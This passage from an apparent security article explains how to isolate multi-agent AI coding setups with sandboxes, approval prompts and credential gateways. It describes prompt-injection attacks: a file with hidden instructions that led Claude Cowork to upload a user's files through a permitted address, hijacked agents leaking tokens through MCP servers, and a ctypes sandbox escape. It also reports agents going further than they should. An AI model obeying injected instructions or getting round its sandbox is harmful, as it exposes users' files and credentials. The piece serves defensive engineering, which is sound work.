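1. It splits the command into words in the same way as the shell.
2. If the command contains a variable, it asks the developer for permission.
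3. It applies the same checks to any nested command, and never treats the whole command more leniently than the part inside.
4. It asks for permission if the command would pass text to a program that could run the text as code.
5. It blocks a short list of clearly destructive commands, even if the developer's settings allow them.

The main difference is that Continue asks for approval when it can't predict what the shell will do. In Adversa AI's live test, it blocked or asked about all 24 harmful commands. The command-line version has an automatic mode that skips the questions. In that mode, Continue blocked six of the commands, and the other 18 ran or would have run. When Continue does ask, stopping those 18 depends on a person refusing them.

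Adversa AI calls this kind of filter the only sound, always-on defence in its survey. That seems too strong, because the survey deliberately leaves out hostile code in packages that a project uses. The command that runs a project's tests can be harmless while the tests contain an attack. A command filter can't prevent this, but operating-system limits also apply to whatever the tests do.

### Approval prompts wear people out

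Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests may well have been harmless. But Anthropic also reports that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish work rather than growing trust.

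*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them (36%). In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action; some reports involved both. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how many accidents approval prompts prevented.

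Clearer approval prompts could help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in released products show only a raw command on one line. Even a developer who understands the command may not know what it will do, because a familiar-looking setup command can run any code in the project's setup script.

Deciding whether to approve an action is harder with several agents, because each approval prompt may show only one harmless-looking step of a leak that involves two agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes prompts that link a request to earlier actions and show their combined effect.

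Claude Code can also use a model to approve actions automatically. Anthropic reports that this "auto mode" catches about 83% of the actions in which Claude goes further than it should. A sandbox also reduces prompts, by making more actions safe enough to run without asking. Anthropic's sandbox reduced prompts by 84%. A similar reduction would cut 150 prompts a day from three agents to 24.

### What a sandbox leaves open

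A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files, network and other programs, but it shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the rest of the computer. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes control of that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor.

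A sandbox's settings can matter more than its type. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. When it is turned on with default settings, those commands can write only to the project and a few other folders, and have no direct network access. But they can read most files on the computer, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. Claude Code's file tools, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run outside this sandbox.

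A hijacked testing agent could therefore read the registry token from inside the sandbox, then send it to another agent through a connecting tool that runs as an MCP server. The developer can block access to particular files, but needs separate rules for shell commands and file tools. Running the whole harness in a container or virtual machine restricts both. Anthropic says developers can also use the command sandbox inside the container or virtual machine as a second layer of protection.

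Attackers can also steal data through a permitted network address. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine whose network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's own service. Outside researchers hid instructions and their own Anthropic key in a file. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the researchers' Anthropic account, so the filter did not block the upload. Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy that accepts only the virtual machine's own session token.

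### CrewAI's weaker fallback

CrewAI's Code Interpreter Tool ran Python code in a Docker container. If Docker was unavailable, the tool ran the code in a weaker sandbox instead. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) disclosed this flaw and three related ones on 30 March.

The weaker sandbox blocked certain Python modules but not ctypes, which lets Python call functions written in C. Hostile code could use ctypes to run commands outside the sandbox. The two other flaws let an attacker read local files and reach internal network services through CrewAI's tools. An attacker could start the chain with prompt injection, but only if the developer had enabled code execution.

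CrewAI replied that it checked for Docker before each run and had documented the fallback used when Docker was unavailable. It accepted, however, that the switch happened without warning and that users might expect Docker's protection throughout. A developer could test the sandbox, lose Docker after a later update, and not notice that the agent was running without it.

A barrier should fail closed, meaning that work stops when the barrier fails. The developer then notices the problem and can fix it before hostile code runs. A tool that instead falls back to a weaker barrier gives attackers a reason to break the stronger one. For example, if hostile code crashed Docker by filling the disk, the next piece of code would run with less protection.

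If a tool fails closed, a broken sandbox can delay a night's work, but for most coding jobs that is much less trouble than replacing every credential on the laptop. CrewAI first considered an option to fail closed, but by 20 May it had removed the tool and its fallback. It now tells developers to use external sandboxes, and says current releases fix all four flaws.

### OpenClaw's default and NanoClaw's containers

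OpenClaw 2.0 did not turn on its sandbox automatically. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* says that, by default, commands run directly on the Gateway's computer without approval prompts. A new user therefore lacks both the sandbox and the approval prompts, the two barriers most likely to stop a hijacked assistant's command.

OpenClaw explains this default by describing the software as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. However, the assistant can still read untrustworthy material when its operator is trustworthy.

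The sandbox is fairly strict once enabled. The standard container has no network access, a read-only system folder and no administrator rights. If a command specifically requests the sandbox and none is available, OpenClaw doesn't run it. That avoids CrewAI's mistake, but it doesn't help users who never turn on the sandbox. The command `openclaw sandbox explain` shows which protections are in effect.

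NanoClaw, an alternative to OpenClaw, treats every agent as potentially malicious and runs each one in its own container to keep the agents apart. With Docker Sandboxes, all these containers also run inside a small virtual machine, which protects the host computer.

NanoClaw also checks any extra folders requested in an agent's configuration against a list of permitted folders, and refuses all of them if the list doesn't exist. The list is outside the agents' containers, so a hijacked agent can't add the developer's home folder to it.

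These defaults make NanoClaw the safer starting point, although a user can weaken them by sharing too many folders. An agent with access to the whole home folder can read the developer's credentials even if the container itself is secure.

### One sandbox around all three agents

Suppose the developer puts all three agents in one virtual machine, along with the project and the registry token. A hijacked testing agent can no longer delete family photos from the laptop or read the developer's browser cookies. But because the agents still share a login, the hijacked one can read the token, change the coding agent's work, alter the other agents' saved sessions and stop their programs.

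OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes three choices: one container for each agent, one for each session, or one shared by all sandboxed sessions. When sandboxing is on, the default is one for each agent. If the developer chooses the shared container, OpenClaw ignores any folders assigned to individual agents. Another setting sandboxes group chats but not the user's main chat, so hostile text in the main chat could still lead to commands on the host.

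Separate containers also fail to isolate agents if the developer connects the same writable folder to all of them. A hijacked agent could leave a hostile script there for the next agent to run, and the attack might even reach the developer's own account. Anthropic fixed three flaws that let Claude Code run a project's code before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for consent, but developers will usually give it for their own projects. The agents should therefore have read-only access to the harness's settings.

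### The laptop with three separate environments

A safer version of the laptop setup runs each agent's whole harness in its own container or virtual machine, together with any MCP servers the agent needs. The table shows a reasonable starting configuration, which a real project would need to adjust.

| | Coding agent | Testing agent | Publishing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files mounted | Its own copy of the project, with settings and build scripts read-only | A read-only copy of the project and an empty temporary folder for each run | The finished build, read-only |
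| Network addresses allowed | Model provider, code-hosting service, approved package server | Model provider, test database | Model provider, credential gateway |
| Credentials present | Its own model login and permission to upload to one branch | Its own model login and the test database password | Its own model login and an access token for the gateway |
| Actions needing approval | Adding a package, changing settings or build scripts, merging into the main version | Contacting a new address | Every release |

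The registry token stays in the credential gateway. A fixed script builds each release from the project's main version in a fresh container, so neither the coding agent nor the testing agent can alter the finished build.

The approval rules resemble those of *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing. It lets agents edit project files freely but asks before they write elsewhere in the home folder, because such changes could alter the agents' own permissions. It always asks before submitting a large computing job, even if the user has turned off routine prompts. Publishing a release should also require approval every time, regardless of that setting.

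All three agents also need to reach a message broker. AX works only within one operating-system account, so the developer could use a networked broker that gives each agent its own login and runs in a separate environment. Sharing one message database file among the containers would be a mistake, because any agent could rewrite the others' messages.

The hidden request in the bug report would now have much less effect:

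1. The coding agent reads the report and follows the attacker's instructions. It can put hostile code in its own copy of the project and upload it to its branch, but it can't read the registry token.
2. The testing agent runs the hostile code. The code can read the project and damage the test database, but it can't connect to the attacker's server.
3. The coding agent tells the publishing agent that the new version is ready. The publishing agent has only the build from the main version, which doesn't include the change.
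4. The attacker now needs the developer to approve a merge and then a release.

The developer has to judge two important requests instead of hundreds of small ones. The attack still succeeds if the developer misses the hostile code both times, so the approval prompts should show what has changed and which build the agent wants to publish.

A hijacked agent might still send data to an attacker's account at the model provider, as with Cowork. A proxy that accepts only the agent's own key would block that route. The coding agent could also put private information in a branch that strangers can read, so the branch should stay private until the developer has reviewed it.

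### What isolation costs

Isolation usually adds little delay compared with the time a model takes to respond. *Airlock* (2026) tested a stronger isolation system with OpenClaw. Local processing time rose by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task, but total time rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The baseline version of OpenClaw already ran in a sandbox, so these figures don't show the full delay added by moving from no isolation.

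*Caging the Agents* (2026) measured the delays caused by gVisor, a program that handles a container's requests so that they don't go straight to the computer's kernel. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a model's response. Reading files in sequence took 20% to 40% longer, which would affect a testing agent more than a chat assistant. Setting up a new container for each command also slows very short commands, and *Sandlock* (2026) describes this setup as disproportionate for a Python command that lasts 50 milliseconds. Keeping one container open for a whole session avoids most of that delay.

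Inconvenience is probably the larger obstacle to sandboxing. OpenClaw's standard container has no network connection, so an agent can't install a missing package until someone changes the settings. Running three environments also requires three model logins, three sets of tools to update and more places to check when something breaks. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that most users of coding agents run no sandbox, although it describes the evidence as anecdotal.

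Containers also suit agents less well than they suit ordinary services. Docker's president, Mark Cavage, told TechTarget that "agents break the container model" because developers normally leave a running container unchanged, while an agent immediately tries to modify its environment.

Running an agent in a virtual machine can make it less reliable and harder to monitor. Cowork became unusable whenever its virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some needed to work with other programs on the computer. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export activity logs, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

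A developer with time to set up only one separate environment should probably use it for the publishing agent. This keeps the registry token away from the two agents that read strangers' bug reports and run unfamiliar code.
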